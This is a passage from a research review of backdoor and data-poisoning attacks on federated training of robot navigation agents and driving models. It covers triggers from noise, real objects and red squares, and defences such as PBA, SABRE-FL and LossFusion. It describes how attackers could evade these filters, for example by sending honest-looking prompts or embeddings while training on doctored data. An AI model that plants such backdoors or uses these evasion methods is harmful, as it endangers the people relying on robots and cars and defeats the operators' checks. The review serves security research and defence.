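Two features of this experiment may lead Krum and similar rules to keep the malicious houses' updates. These rules favour typical updates, and a malicious house trains on ordinary steps 70% of the time, so its update may look more typical than that of an honest house with unusual rooms. Also, two or more malicious houses take part in about a quarter of the rounds, and the identical noise pulls their updates in the same direction and closer together. Counting how often each rule kept the malicious houses would test this explanation, but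 Zhang and colleagues do not report those counts.

They argue that distances between updates reveal so little because most of an update's length typically comes from a few weights that change a lot, while the attack may show up in the many weights that change only slightly. Two updates can then be close by Krum's measure even though only one contains a backdoor.

The median and trimmed mean do not exclude whole houses, so their results need another explanation. The reason may be that both rules ignore how much data each house has. A malicious house with few routes has little weight under FedAvg but counts as much as any other house under these two rules.

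FLTrust's poor navigation may have helped the attacker. An agent that training has left unsure of the way needs a smaller push to choose the bedroom than one that strongly prefers the kitchen doorway. This would fit the results for CLIP-ViL on RxR, where FLTrust lowered ordinary success the most and also raised the ASR from 0.73 to 0.96. It fits EnvDrop on RxR less well, since FLTrust reduced that agent's success from 33.5% to 21.1% but its ASR was lower than with the trimmed mean or Bulyan.

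### More malicious houses, more poison

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with 10, 15, 20, 40 and all 61 houses malicious. With more malicious houses, the ASR rose faster and, for EnvDrop, also ended higher. With 20 or more, ordinary navigation suffered so visibly that they no longer considered the attack a backdoor.

The standard defences failed with fewer malicious houses. With ten, or 16% of the federation, the attack success rate was close to 1 under every standard defence. At that number, a round contains two malicious houses on average, and 91% of rounds contain at least one.

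Every experiment used at least five malicious houses, though one or two would be more likely in a real fleet. The malicious houses also took part until the end of training, so the results don't show how long the backdoor would last if they left.

Poisoning more of the data did not reliably make the attack stronger. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned steps in the malicious houses, CLIP-ViL's ASR went down. EnvDrop's was high at 30% and 50%, and about the same at 10% as at 100%. Poisoning half the steps or more also lowered ordinary success by about 3 points with CLIP-ViL and 6 with EnvDrop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that so much noise damages the agent's understanding of scenes and makes the trigger harder to recognise.

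Poisoning a small share of the data can be enough if the server chooses the wrong defence. When attackers poisoned 10% of steps in the malicious houses, which is under 1% of all steps in the federation, the attack success rate against EnvDrop was almost three times as high under Multi-Krum as under FedAvg.

### A digital trigger and a "black box" that the attacker owns

The trigger in these experiments is noise that exists only in the image files. To use it in a real home, an attacker would have to add the noise to the robot's camera images as they arrive, and someone with that much access could probably command the robot directly. An illustration in the study shows a red flag as the trigger, but the experiments used only noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be practical enough because a real object would look different from each point in the building.

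Zhang and colleagues also call their attack "black-box", because the clients know only their own data and update, the training settings and the loss. The term usually means that an attacker can query a model and see its outputs but not its internals, which is how *AdvNav* uses it. But a client in FedVLN receives every weight of the shared model, computes gradients on it and, by Zhang and colleagues' own description, can send back any parameters it likes.

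NAW doesn't use this freedom. The malicious houses follow the training procedure on corrupted data and return the result. They don't enlarge their updates, as in model replacement, or direct the backdoor into weights that honest training rarely changes, as in Neurotoxin. The ASR of 0.85 therefore comes from a fairly simple attack, and more capable attackers might do better.

A client that holds the model could also attack without poisoning anything. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) describes a method that changes the appearance of 3D objects in a simulated building until a trained agent reacts to them as the attacker wants. The attacker uses differentiable rendering to calculate how each change to an object's surface would affect the agent's decision. The altered objects made the agent stop immediately or follow a route of the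 attacker's choosing, though the attack worked much better on the instructions and routes used to design the objects. This study tested multi-step routes, which NAW did not. The method normally requires the model's weights, which every household in a federation has. Robust aggregation offers no protection because the attacker sends the server nothing unusual.

### Real objects and newer agents

The closest later experiment used ordinary objects instead of noise as triggers. In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (2024), He, Chen and colleagues trained two newer agents, HAMT and RecBERT, to stop when they saw a yoga ball, a particular wall painting or a particular door. These agents use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL use older recurrent networks. The training was centralized, and the attacker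 controlled all of it.

He and colleagues pasted photographs of the objects into the training images, then tested the agents in building scans that included the real objects. The agents stopped 100% of the time in every combination of agent and object. HAMT completed 66.2% of ordinary routes with the yoga-ball backdoor and 65.9% without a backdoor. Doctored pictures can therefore produce a backdoor that responds to a real object seen from a robot's position, which the noise experiments could not show.

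The physical tests were small. The yoga-ball test had 52 pairs of routes and instructions, but people wrote only 12 of the instructions, and the other 40 were ChatGPT paraphrases. The experimenters also moved the agent along the correct route, so it was certain to meet the trigger. In a broader test, He and colleagues digitally pasted the yoga ball into 99 other routes in unseen buildings, and HAMT stopped in 97% of cases.

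Their intermediate results matter more for a federation. Teaching HAMT to stop at the yoga ball, the kind of attack possible from a single house, worked in 75% of cases. To reach 100%, He and colleagues had to retrain the agent's visual encoder, the network that turns images into features, so that images containing the trigger produced features similar to those of the word "Stop". Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered the backdoor's success rate to 73%, and they restored it by adding a reward for stopping at the trigger.

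In a federation, a malicious house would face both obstacles, because it would probably receive a visual encoder that somebody else had already trained, and most of the other houses would keep applying the ordinary reward. In their main experiments, He and colleagues also poisoned 20% of all training data, eight times the share that five malicious houses contributed in the NAW experiment. Poisoning only 5% still gave a 94% success rate after reinforcement learning, but the attacker again had full control over the training.

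He and colleagues criticise the NAW study for overlooking physical triggers, but their own backdoor has a simpler task. To stop once, a robot needs to recognise only one object, while following a marked path requires it to choose the right direction repeatedly. *BEAT* (2025) describes an attack on agents built on vision-language models that avoids this difficulty. Once the trigger object appears, the agent switches to the attacker's goal and keeps pursuing it, so the attacker needs no trail of markers. But here too, the attacker fine-tunes the whole model and then distributes it.

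Other recent attacks on navigation agents need no access to training. *VIRUS*, a 2026 conference paper, inserts false information into the memory that an agent builds up as it searches for an object, so one deception keeps affecting later plans. *AdvNav* alters what agents see as they navigate, and targets HAMT and MapGPT, which is based on a large language model. Its attack success rate is the share of instructions that an agent completes normally but fails under attack, so getting lost anywhere counts as a success for the attacker. This rate can't be compared directly with NAW's 0.85, which counts single moves towards a chosen view.

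Nobody appears to have repeated the NAW experiment on HAMT, RecBERT or any later agent under federated training. Pretraining is part of the difficulty. Zhou and Wang chose agents without pretraining on navigation data for FedVLN because such pretraining normally pools recordings from many houses, which defeats the purpose of keeping them private. A federated version of HAMT would also need federated pretraining, and attackers who control some of the houses might then be able to influence the visual encoder that He and colleagues had to alter.

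## Does comparing small prompts instead of whole models expose the attackers?

Rules that compare whole model updates did not stop the Navigation as Wish (NAW) attack, so Zhang and colleagues designed Prompt-Based Aggregation (PBA). It adds two short lists of learnable numbers, called *prompts*, to every house's copy of the agent. The server compares how training changed each house's prompts, and uses only that comparison to decide which houses' model updates to accept. In unseen buildings, PBA lowered NAW's attack success rate (ASR) by 4 to 25 percentage points. But the backdoor still worked in all four settings, and agents chose the marked view at 41% to 76% of the steps that contained one.

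### What the prompts record

An agent that follows a long instruction needs different words at different points. In a corridor, "walk along the corridor" matters and "stop at the table" does not yet. The agent's attention layer handles this by giving each word a weight:

$$\beta_{t,j} = \text{softmax}_j\big(u_j^\top W_U\, h_t\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is a vector that describes what the agent sees at step $t$, $u_j$ is the vector for word $j$, and $W_U$ is a learned matrix. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The agent then averages the word vectors using these weights and chooses its move based on this average and $h_t$.

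Zhang and colleagues expect this link between words and views to be much the same in every honest house, however different the rooms look. A backdoored agent ignores the instruction when it sees the noise, so its attention becomes erratic. A house trains for only a few passes per round, which hardly changes the attention layer itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted something that adapts faster, and added one prompt to the visual vector and another to every word vector:

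$$h'_t = h_t + p_V, \qquad u'_j = u_j + p_L$$

Only the visual prompt $p_V$ can change how the agent divides its attention between words. With both prompts in place, the score of word $j$ is

$$(u_j + p_L)^\top W_U h'_t = u_j^\top W_U h'_t + p_L^\top W_U h'_t$$

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect the attention weights. The language prompt $p_L$ may still carry useful evidence because it can shift the averaged instruction that the agent uses afterwards, but it cannot reveal disturbed attention weights. Zhang and colleagues did not test either prompt alone.

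### One round with twelve houses

1. The server sends the twelve houses the global model and a pair of starting prompts, which are the same in every round.
2. Each house trains the model and the prompts together on its own data, and returns the changes to both.
3. The server joins each house's two prompt updates into one list, reduces every number to its sign, and computes the cosine similarity between each pair of houses. If no entry is zero, this equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of entries with matching signs. Two houses that agree on 75 of 100 entries have a similarity of 0.5.
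4. The server selects houses one at a time, much as Multi-Krum does. If it expects one attacker, it adds up the ten highest of each house's eleven similarities and selects the house with the largest total. It repeats this among the remaining houses, using one fewer similarity each time, and stops when four are left.
5. The server averages the model updates of the eight selected houses, weighted by their amounts of data. It discards the other four updates and all the prompt updates.

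The selection stops when $2m_e + 2$ houses remain, where $m_e$ is the number of attackers the server expects. Zhang and colleagues set $m_e$ to the true average of one (20% of the five malicious houses), but a real operator would have to guess it. Even when the guess is right and the filter works perfectly, in a round with one malicious house the server discards three honest updates along with the malicious one.

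Because the server compares only the prompts, PBA might work alongside secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. The houses would reveal their prompts, and the server would select eight houses and add up their masked model updates. The houses would have to wait until after the selection to agree on their masks. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

### How much of the backdoor survives

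The table gives the ASR of NAW in unseen buildings. The last two columns show the resulting chance that an agent follows five marked steps in a row, assuming the steps are independent.

| Data and agent | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, PBA | Five steps, FedAvg | Five steps, PBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
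| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

PBA had the lowest ASR of any defence in every row. It worked far better on RxR, possibly because that data set's instructions are tied more closely to what the agent sees along the way, which would make disturbed attention easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues claim that PBA reduced ASR by about 40% on RxR. Compared with FedAvg, ASR in unseen buildings fell by 38% for EnvDrop and 33% for CLIP-ViL.

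PBA also helped against the two older attacks, which Zhang and colleagues tested on R2R. It cut the ASR of the distributed backdoor attack from 0.57 to 0.29 with EnvDrop and from 0.71 to 0.59 with CLIP-ViL. It cut the ASR of BadNets from 0.89 to 0.75 with EnvDrop and from 0.92 to 0.82 with CLIP-ViL. Ordinary navigation performance under these attacks stayed within 0.2 percentage points of FedAvg's.

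The remaining ASR means that the filter often accepted malicious updates. If PBA had always ranked the malicious houses last, the filter could have accepted a malicious update only in a round that included all five of them. Such a round occurs about once in 7,500, and training lasted about 600 rounds. Zhang and colleagues show the similarities for one round in which the malicious house stood out clearly, but they do not report how often malicious houses stood out.

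A filter has to catch nearly every attack to remove a backdoor that honest training hardly disturbs. In the simplified single-weight model, with one attacker in every round and honest houses pulling the weight back by 1%, the weight settles at 0.90 under plain averaging. If a filter keeps eight houses and accepts the malicious one half the time, the weight settles at 0.87. If it accepts the malicious house only one time in ten, the weight still reaches 0.56.

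With ten or more malicious houses out of 61, PBA failed as completely as the standard defences. The malicious houses all train on the same noise, so when several take part in a round, their prompts may change in similar ways and raise each other's scores.

### Is it the size of the prompts that matters?

Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of PBA on R2R. PBA-Param, which compares the attention layer's weights instead of prompts, did worse than PBA. PBA-Input, which adds the prompts where the agent first reads its input instead of just before the attention layer, did better than PBA-Param but worse than PBA. Where the prompts are added therefore seems to matter, as the argument about attention would predict.

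Zhang and colleagues also argue that small vectors are more sensitive, because a few large changes dominate a whole-model update and can hide the attack. But PBA keeps only the sign of each entry, so all entries count equally. A server could do the same with the whole update, but they do not report testing this.

PBA-Param may also have differed from PBA in more than its inputs. According to the appendix, both use the same sign-based formula, but the plot of the example round shows distances for PBA-Param and similarities for PBA. If the experiment also used distances for PBA-Param, PBA's sign-based formula may explain some of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues attribute to prompts.

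### Two impossible or misplaced numbers

A filter that discards a third of the updates might be expected to harm ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues report that PBA performed about as well as FedAvg when nobody attacked, but part of the table behind this claim cannot be right. For EnvDrop in unseen R2R buildings, it gives a success rate of 46.5% and a path-weighted success (SPL) of 52.8%. SPL is

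$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. The fraction is never above 1, so SPL can never exceed the success rate. FedAvg's SPL was 43.4%, so 52.8 may be a misprint for 42.8.

The entry for EnvDrop on RxR is also doubtful. PBA supposedly raised its success in unseen buildings from 33.5% to 39.2%, almost exactly CLIP-ViL's 39.4% under FedAvg, and the SPL beside it is printed as "34.7.3". CLIP-ViL's figures may have ended up in the wrong row. The results for CLIP-ViL look sound, with losses of 0.7 points on R2R and 0.4 on RxR. None of these errors affects the ASR results, which come from a separate table, though each of those is also a single figure. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning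 in the Wild* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's effectiveness, its stability and the loss in ordinary performance together, instead of one success figure from the end of training.

### An attacker who knows about the prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested one attacker who adapts to PBA. He poisons the model as before but returns the prompts unchanged, so they contain no information about his training. In unseen R2R buildings, the ASR rose from 0.76 to 0.80 for CLIP-ViL and from 0.64 to 0.68 for EnvDrop. EnvDrop's ASR was also 0.68 under FedAvg, so PBA no longer lowered it.

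Their explanation is that unchanged prompts are easy to filter out because they lack the similarity that honest prompts share. But if the server had filtered them out consistently, the ASR would have dropped towards 0.05, the rate for an agent without a backdoor. The formula is also undefined for an unchanged prompt, because the update is all zeros and the cosine between a zero vector and any other vector is zero divided by zero. Whether the server keeps such a house depends on how the code handles that case.

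A more careful attacker could train twice, once on his untouched recordings to get the prompt update and once on the doctored ones to get the model update. His prompts would look like an honest house's because they would come from honest training. This would double his computing and require control over the training software, which he would also need to return unchanged prompts. PBA does not check that a house's two updates come from the same training run. Attestation by trusted hardware could establish that and would limit the attacker to poisoning his data, but poisoned data alone already gave the ASR of 0.76.

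*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 40% tested defences against simplistic attacks, which can make a defence look more robust than it is.

### SABRE-FL: checking the pictures' embeddings

A stronger filter exists for image classification. In *SABRE-FL*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) studied classifiers built on CLIP, a pair of pretrained networks that turn pictures and captions into comparable vectors called *embeddings*. Both networks stay fixed, and clients train only a few vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a" before each class name. These vectors are also called prompts. They are the part of the model that clients share, so any backdoor has to work through them.

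In the attack, a quarter of the clients are malicious. Each learns a barely visible noise pattern that moves a picture's embedding towards a class of the attacker's choice, adds it to some training pictures, and relabels them as that class. Khan and colleagues reasoned that a shift large enough to fool the classifier should also be large enough to detect. Before federated training begins, the server takes a public collection of photographs, Caltech-101, adds such noise to some of them, and trains a small network $D$ to recognise the altered embeddings. In each round, client $k$ sends the embeddings $z_j^k$ of its $n_k$ pictures along with its prompt update. The server calculates the share that looks altered,

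$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} D(z_j^k)$$

and discards the $m$ clients with the highest scores. It has to know or assume $m$, the number of malicious clients.

The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that the shared model assigned to the attacker's class. The middle column gives the best result among the trimmed mean, the median, norm clipping and a defence called FLAME, which is unrelated to the robot-arm benchmark of the same name.

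| Pictures | No defence | Best other defence | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The defence was weaker with 32 clients, where the attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time on aircraft and 14.1% on textures. The 32-client results for pets and textures exactly match those of another test in which two malicious clients deliberately stayed in, so both tables may describe the same runs.

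SABRE-FL became unreliable when clients had very different data. Khan and colleagues controlled this with a parameter $\alpha$, where smaller values spread the classes less evenly across clients. For aircraft at $\alpha = 0.9$, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 0.1%. At 0.3, the attack still succeeded 83.9% of the time with the defence, and at 0.1 it succeeded more often with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). One possible reason is that the detector makes more mistakes on some classes than on others. When every client has a mixture of classes, these mistakes raise all the clients' scores about equally, but an honest client with mostly one difficult class can score higher than an attacker.

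Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ShadowFPT* that detecting anomalies in prompt updates is not enough by itself to defend this kind of federated prompt training.

### Would SABRE-FL work for robots?

The detector needs a visual encoder that is fixed and identical in every house. Many robots could meet this condition, but a fleet that also trained its encoder would change the embeddings that the detector was trained to assess.

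Poisoned pictures also have to make up a noticeable share of a house's data. NAW adds noise to one view at 30% of steps, so if each step had ten views, only 3% of the pictures would contain noise. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures would flag 7.7% of the malicious house's pictures and 5% of a typical honest house's. Such error rates are consistent with the accuracy of more than 90% that Khan and colleagues report on new data sets. Honest houses could easily differ from one another by more than this 2.7-point gap.

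The type of trigger matters even more. A detector trained on artificial noise cannot be expected to flag a photograph of a real yoga ball or striped umbrella, because the photograph's embedding is normal for that object. If the attacker changes only the recorded actions or rewards, or uses a word in the instruction as the trigger, the pictures contain no evidence of the attack. The server would need a detector that examines pictures, instructions and actions together and does not mistake unusual but honest combinations for attacks.

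Clients would also have to send truthful embeddings. An attacker who controls the software could send embeddings of his clean recordings and train on the doctored ones, just as he could with PBA's prompts. Honest owners would give up some privacy, because CLIP embeddings are made to be compared with captions. A server that held one for every view in a home could search them for "a person asleep in bed" without reconstructing any pictures. Khan and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, but argue that embeddings from a fixed encoder are less likely to reveal private details than gradients are.

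## Can poisoned cars misdirect the rest of a fleet?

A navigation agent picks one of a few views, but a driving model usually outputs numbers, such as a steering angle or the points of a path. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tests two attacks on a federated model that predicts a car's path. One ruined the predictions under four of the eight defences tested. The other planted a backdoor that bends the predicted path to the right when a red square comes into view. The paper concludes that no existing defence effectively countered the backdoor, but in its figures the backdoor's average effect is small, and several defences reduced it.

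### A path of 17 points

The model receives one camera image and predicts 17 points in three dimensions along the car's future path. The images come from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which covers 14 European countries. Satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded where each car really went, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The loss is the average error per point,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\lVert p_i - \hat p_i\rVert_1$$

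where $p_i$ is the true point, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted one, and the norm adds up the errors in the three coordinates.

Four of the 40 cars in the simulated federation were malicious, and the server drew ten cars in each of 30 rounds. A round had one malicious car on average, but about 30% of rounds had none and 26% had two or more. Each car received 60 new images every round, because a real car might have to delete old recordings to make room.

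### Why regression needs a different attack

An attacker can corrupt a classifier's training data just by replacing one label with another from a fixed list. Predicting a path is a *regression* task, in which the answer is a continuous quantity, so the attacker must also decide how far to move it. In *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked a steering model. They point out that even a minor attack can disturb a regression model's outputs overall, which can reveal the attack. Their method chooses a new range of steering labels to corrupt in each round, based on what worked in earlier rounds.

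Path prediction is a regression task, so the error an attack can cause also has no upper limit, unlike a classifier's error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. A predicted path can be a billion metres off.

### FLStealth: damage that resembles honest training

Garg and colleagues' untargeted attack, FLStealth, exploits this. A malicious car first trains an honest model $\theta_H$ on its data. It then trains a second model $\theta_B$, also starting from the global model, to minimise

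$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B)$$

The first term rewards bad predictions, and the second is the mean squared difference between the two models' weights. The car sends $\theta_B$ to the server. Garg and colleagues set $\kappa$ to $10^{-9}$, which has to be tiny because the second term is also tiny. At a loss of 3, the first term is $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and moving every weight by 0.00005 adds $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ to the second.

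The table compares FLStealth with several older attacks by the shared model's loss on clean test images over the last ten rounds, averaged over ten runs. Label flipping multiplies the true paths by −100, gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss, and shuffling reorders rows of weights. PCA Defense, like Krum, relies on honest updates resembling one another.

| Defence | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Shuffling | FLStealth |
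|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
| PCA Defense | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
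| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The huge average losses are weak evidence of how often FLStealth succeeds. If nine runs under FLTrust had ended with a loss of 3 and the tenth with about 4,800, the average would still be 484. Garg and colleagues report that FLStealth got past LFR only rarely. The median loss over the ten runs, or the number of ruined runs, would compare the defences more fairly.

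They say they chose settings that favoured the defences, but this is doubtful for two of the rules. Krum was set to allow for four attackers among ten updates, one more than its guarantee permits. The trimmed mean dropped two values at each end, so it could not remove all three values if three attackers sent extremes in the same direction. Only 4% of rounds include three or more malicious cars, but about 72% of 30-round runs contain at least one such round, and one could be enough because the loss has no upper limit.

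### Testing updates on the server's own images

The last three defences in the table ignore how an update looks and measure how well the resulting model predicts. The server needs a clean set of images $D$ for this. For each client $k$, Loss Defense and LFR (loss-function-based rejection) calculate

$$a_k = \ell(D;\theta_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_k = \ell(D;\bar\theta) - \ell(D;\bar\theta_{-k})$$

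respectively. Here $\theta_k$ is the client's own model, $\bar\theta$ is the average of all the models, and $\bar\theta_{-k}$ is the average without client $k$. Loss Defense discards the four clients whose own models predict worst. LFR removes clients one after another according to how much each of them worsens the average.

Loss Defense stops FLStealth because a model trained to predict badly has a high loss. It misses shuffling because shuffling hardly changes the loss of the attacker's own model. The damage occurs when the server averages that model with others that are arranged differently. LFR catches shuffling because it tests the average.

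But LFR can fail when two attackers partly cancel each other out. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0, eight honest cars send 0, and two malicious cars send 10 and −8. The average is 0.2. Removing the first attacker would move it to −0.89, and removing the second would move it to 1.11, so each attacker seems to be keeping the average close to 0. Removing an honest car would move it only to 0.22, so LFR removes four honest cars instead, and the average rises to 0.33. Garg and colleagues observed this kind of failure with both FLStealth and gradient ascent.

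LossFusion, the paper's own proposal, runs both defences separately and keeps whichever combined model has the lower loss on $D$, so an attack has to get past both. LossFusion kept the loss at or below 3.09 against all four attacks.

### The Off-Track Attack

The backdoor, called the Off-Track Attack, requires only altered training data. In 30% of its images, a malicious car adds a red square at a random position and bends the last five points of the true path to the right. Each malicious car alters 18 images per round. The total for the whole run is about 540 images, or 3% of all training images.

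Garg and colleagues chose this design by trial and error. The square's colour made no difference, but the attack weakened once the square was smaller than about 5% of the image height, so they used 10%. A square in the centre of the image worked best, but they rejected it because an attacker would have to hold it up in the middle of the road. They also tried to teach the model to drive straight on or to zigzag, but this failed. The model did not learn the trigger if they poisoned too few images, and poisoning too many made the car's model easy to identify as malicious.

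The bend is far ahead of the car. The twelfth point is 80 metres away, if the distances are in metres. The printed formula contains a stray factor that puts the last five points at 275 to 1,355 metres; without it, they lie at 95 to 155 metres. A car that predicts a new path from every image follows only the first few metres of each path, which the doctored labels leave unchanged. A real board would also look smaller from farther away. One that filled 10% of the image height at 10 metres would fill only 5% at 20 metres, so the car would be close to it before the trigger worked. Whether the bend would affect the steering depends on how far the model carries it over to the nearer points, and Garg and colleagues did not let the model drive.

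### Does it evade every defence?

They measured the backdoor's effect by pasting red squares into the test images and comparing the loss with the loss on the clean versions. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Defence | Clean images | With red square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| PCA Defense | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
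| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

The original table lists 0.33 for LFR, which does not match the two losses beside it. With the corrected value, LFR and FLTrust did worse than using no defence.

Garg and colleagues say that loss-based filters fail because a backdoored model still has a low loss on images without the red square. Yet they also call Loss Defense and LossFusion effective against the attack, since both cut the difference by about 40%. Discarding cars at random would not achieve this, so if the reduction is real, the malicious cars' models must have had a slightly higher loss on clean images. That is plausible, since each trained on only 42 clean images instead of 60.

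Multi-Krum cut the difference by more than 80%. Its clean loss was 3.24, barely above the 3.19 without a defence and below the 3.27 with PCA Defense, so high clean loss is a weak reason for Garg and colleagues to discount the result. Their better argument is that the Multi-Krum model followed the trigger in predictions they inspected, though they don't say how often.

These differences in loss are hard to translate into effects on the road. A rise in loss is never larger than the average shift of the predicted points, so it gives a minimum for that shift. If only the last five points move, a difference of 0.33 means they move at least $0.33 \times 17/5 \approx 1.1$ metres on average, and 0.06 means at least 0.2 metres. The real shift could be much larger, because in some scenes a bend to the right brings a poor prediction closer to the true path, which lowers the loss. The average also doesn't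 show whether the path drifts slightly in every scene or turns sharply in a few. A more direct measure would be the share of test scenes in which the square pushes the path out of its lane.

The table also lacks a baseline, because Garg and colleagues did not score an unpoisoned model on the triggered images. The red square might disturb that model too. In the navigation experiments, which included this check, agents without a backdoor chose the marked view 5 to 9% of the time. Some of the 0.33 here, and perhaps all of Multi-Krum's 0.06, could be errors that an unpoisoned model would also make.

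The way the researchers divided the data, on the other hand, probably helped the defences. They assigned images to cars at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Every car had the same mixture of roads and weather, so honest updates resembled one another more than they would in a real fleet. The backdoor often survived filtering, but the researchers did not test Krum or the trimmed mean against it, so their results don't show that every defence fails.

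### One staged photograph

Garg and colleagues also tested the trigger outside the data set. They photographed a person beside a road in Singapore holding up a computer screen that showed the pattern, then digitally removed the person to make a matching picture without the trigger. A poisoned model trained with LossFusion predicted a reasonable path on the edited picture. On the original, it predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction.

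This example suggests that the backdoor can respond to a pattern captured by a camera, but the two pictures differ in more than the pattern. A person at the roadside might change the predicted path even without the pattern. A third photograph of the same person with a blank screen could have ruled this out.

### Steering and collisions

Later studies report much larger effects, but their measurements are less convincing. In *SecFedDrive*, Kumar, Ebbrecht and colleagues (2024) put a small green patch on training images for a federated steering model. With one malicious client out of ten, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, and the loss on clean images did not rise. They count an attack as successful when the attacker's label overrides the model's prediction, but they do not say how close the predicted steering angle must be to that label.

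Kumar and colleagues' defence lowered the attack's success rate to about 2%. It compares each video frame with the one before and removes frames that differ too much, then searches the model for small patterns that force a particular output. The frame check alone left a success rate of 32 to 34%. This check runs before local training, so it could protect an honest car whose recordings somebody else had altered, but the owner of a malicious car could switch it off. It would also discard some of the most valuable recordings, such as a squirrel running across the road, which the paper gives as an example of a false alarm. The printed rule for the pattern search has an error, because it flags clients with unusually large patterns, whereas a backdoor should produce an unusually small one.

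Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated cars that learn from reward to keep their distance on a highway. Two of the ten clients were malicious. Under plain averaging, three backdoor attacks succeeded 82 to 90% of the time, and cars avoided a collision in only 14 to 27% of tests. If those tests were ordinary driving, the attacks would hardly count as backdoors, because any operator would notice the collisions.

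Such crude attacks may also be easier to filter. The median, FLTrust and three other existing rules held all three backdoors below 10% with no collisions, as did the new defence, SecApp. In the navigation experiments, though, FLTrust had made the backdoor stronger. The simulated cars receive only eight numbers, such as gaps and speeds, and every rule scored 100% when nobody attacked, so the task is too easy to show how much a defence reduces normal performance.

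*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (Shit and Subudhi, 2025) reports drone collision rates above 40% with FedAvg under attack and at most 6% with its own system. That system uses both a trimmed mean and a separate layer for avoiding nearby drones, and the attackers sent false positions as well as poisoned updates. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of poisoning or of the trimmed mean.

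### Poisoned predictions of the future

Some newer driving systems use a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes a given action. A planner compares these predictions and picks an action. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *Poster: FedWM-Guard*, describe how malicious cars could leave predictions for the next moment intact and corrupt only those further ahead, for example by making an obstacle vanish after several predicted steps. The usual check of short-range error would miss this. The Off-Track Attack already works in a similar way, leaving the first twelve points unchanged.

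Their proposed server would run each car's updated model through hidden test scenes and compare its long-range predictions with those of a trusted model. This would expose a backdoor only if the scenes happened to contain its trigger. On the road, each car would also compare its predictions with what its sensors later observed. This second check doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it can test only the predictions for the action the car took, not those for the actions it rejected. If the predictions kept failing, a simpler controller that does not use the world model would restrict what the car may do. Liu and Papadimitratos have published a plan for testing the attack and the defence in a driving simulator, but no results so far.

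## What happens when the agents learn from reward?

The simulated highway cars trained by *federated reinforcement learning*, without an expert to copy. Each agent uses the rewards it earns to compute an update for a shared *policy*, a model that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An attacker can falsify the rewards or the surroundings, and the server has to check noisier updates.

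In the usual round, as Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each agent $i$ follows the current policy $\theta$ for $B$ runs and records its observations, actions and rewards. The simplest way to turn these runs into an update is a method called REINFORCE:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^k \mid s_h^k)\Big]\,(R_k - b)$$

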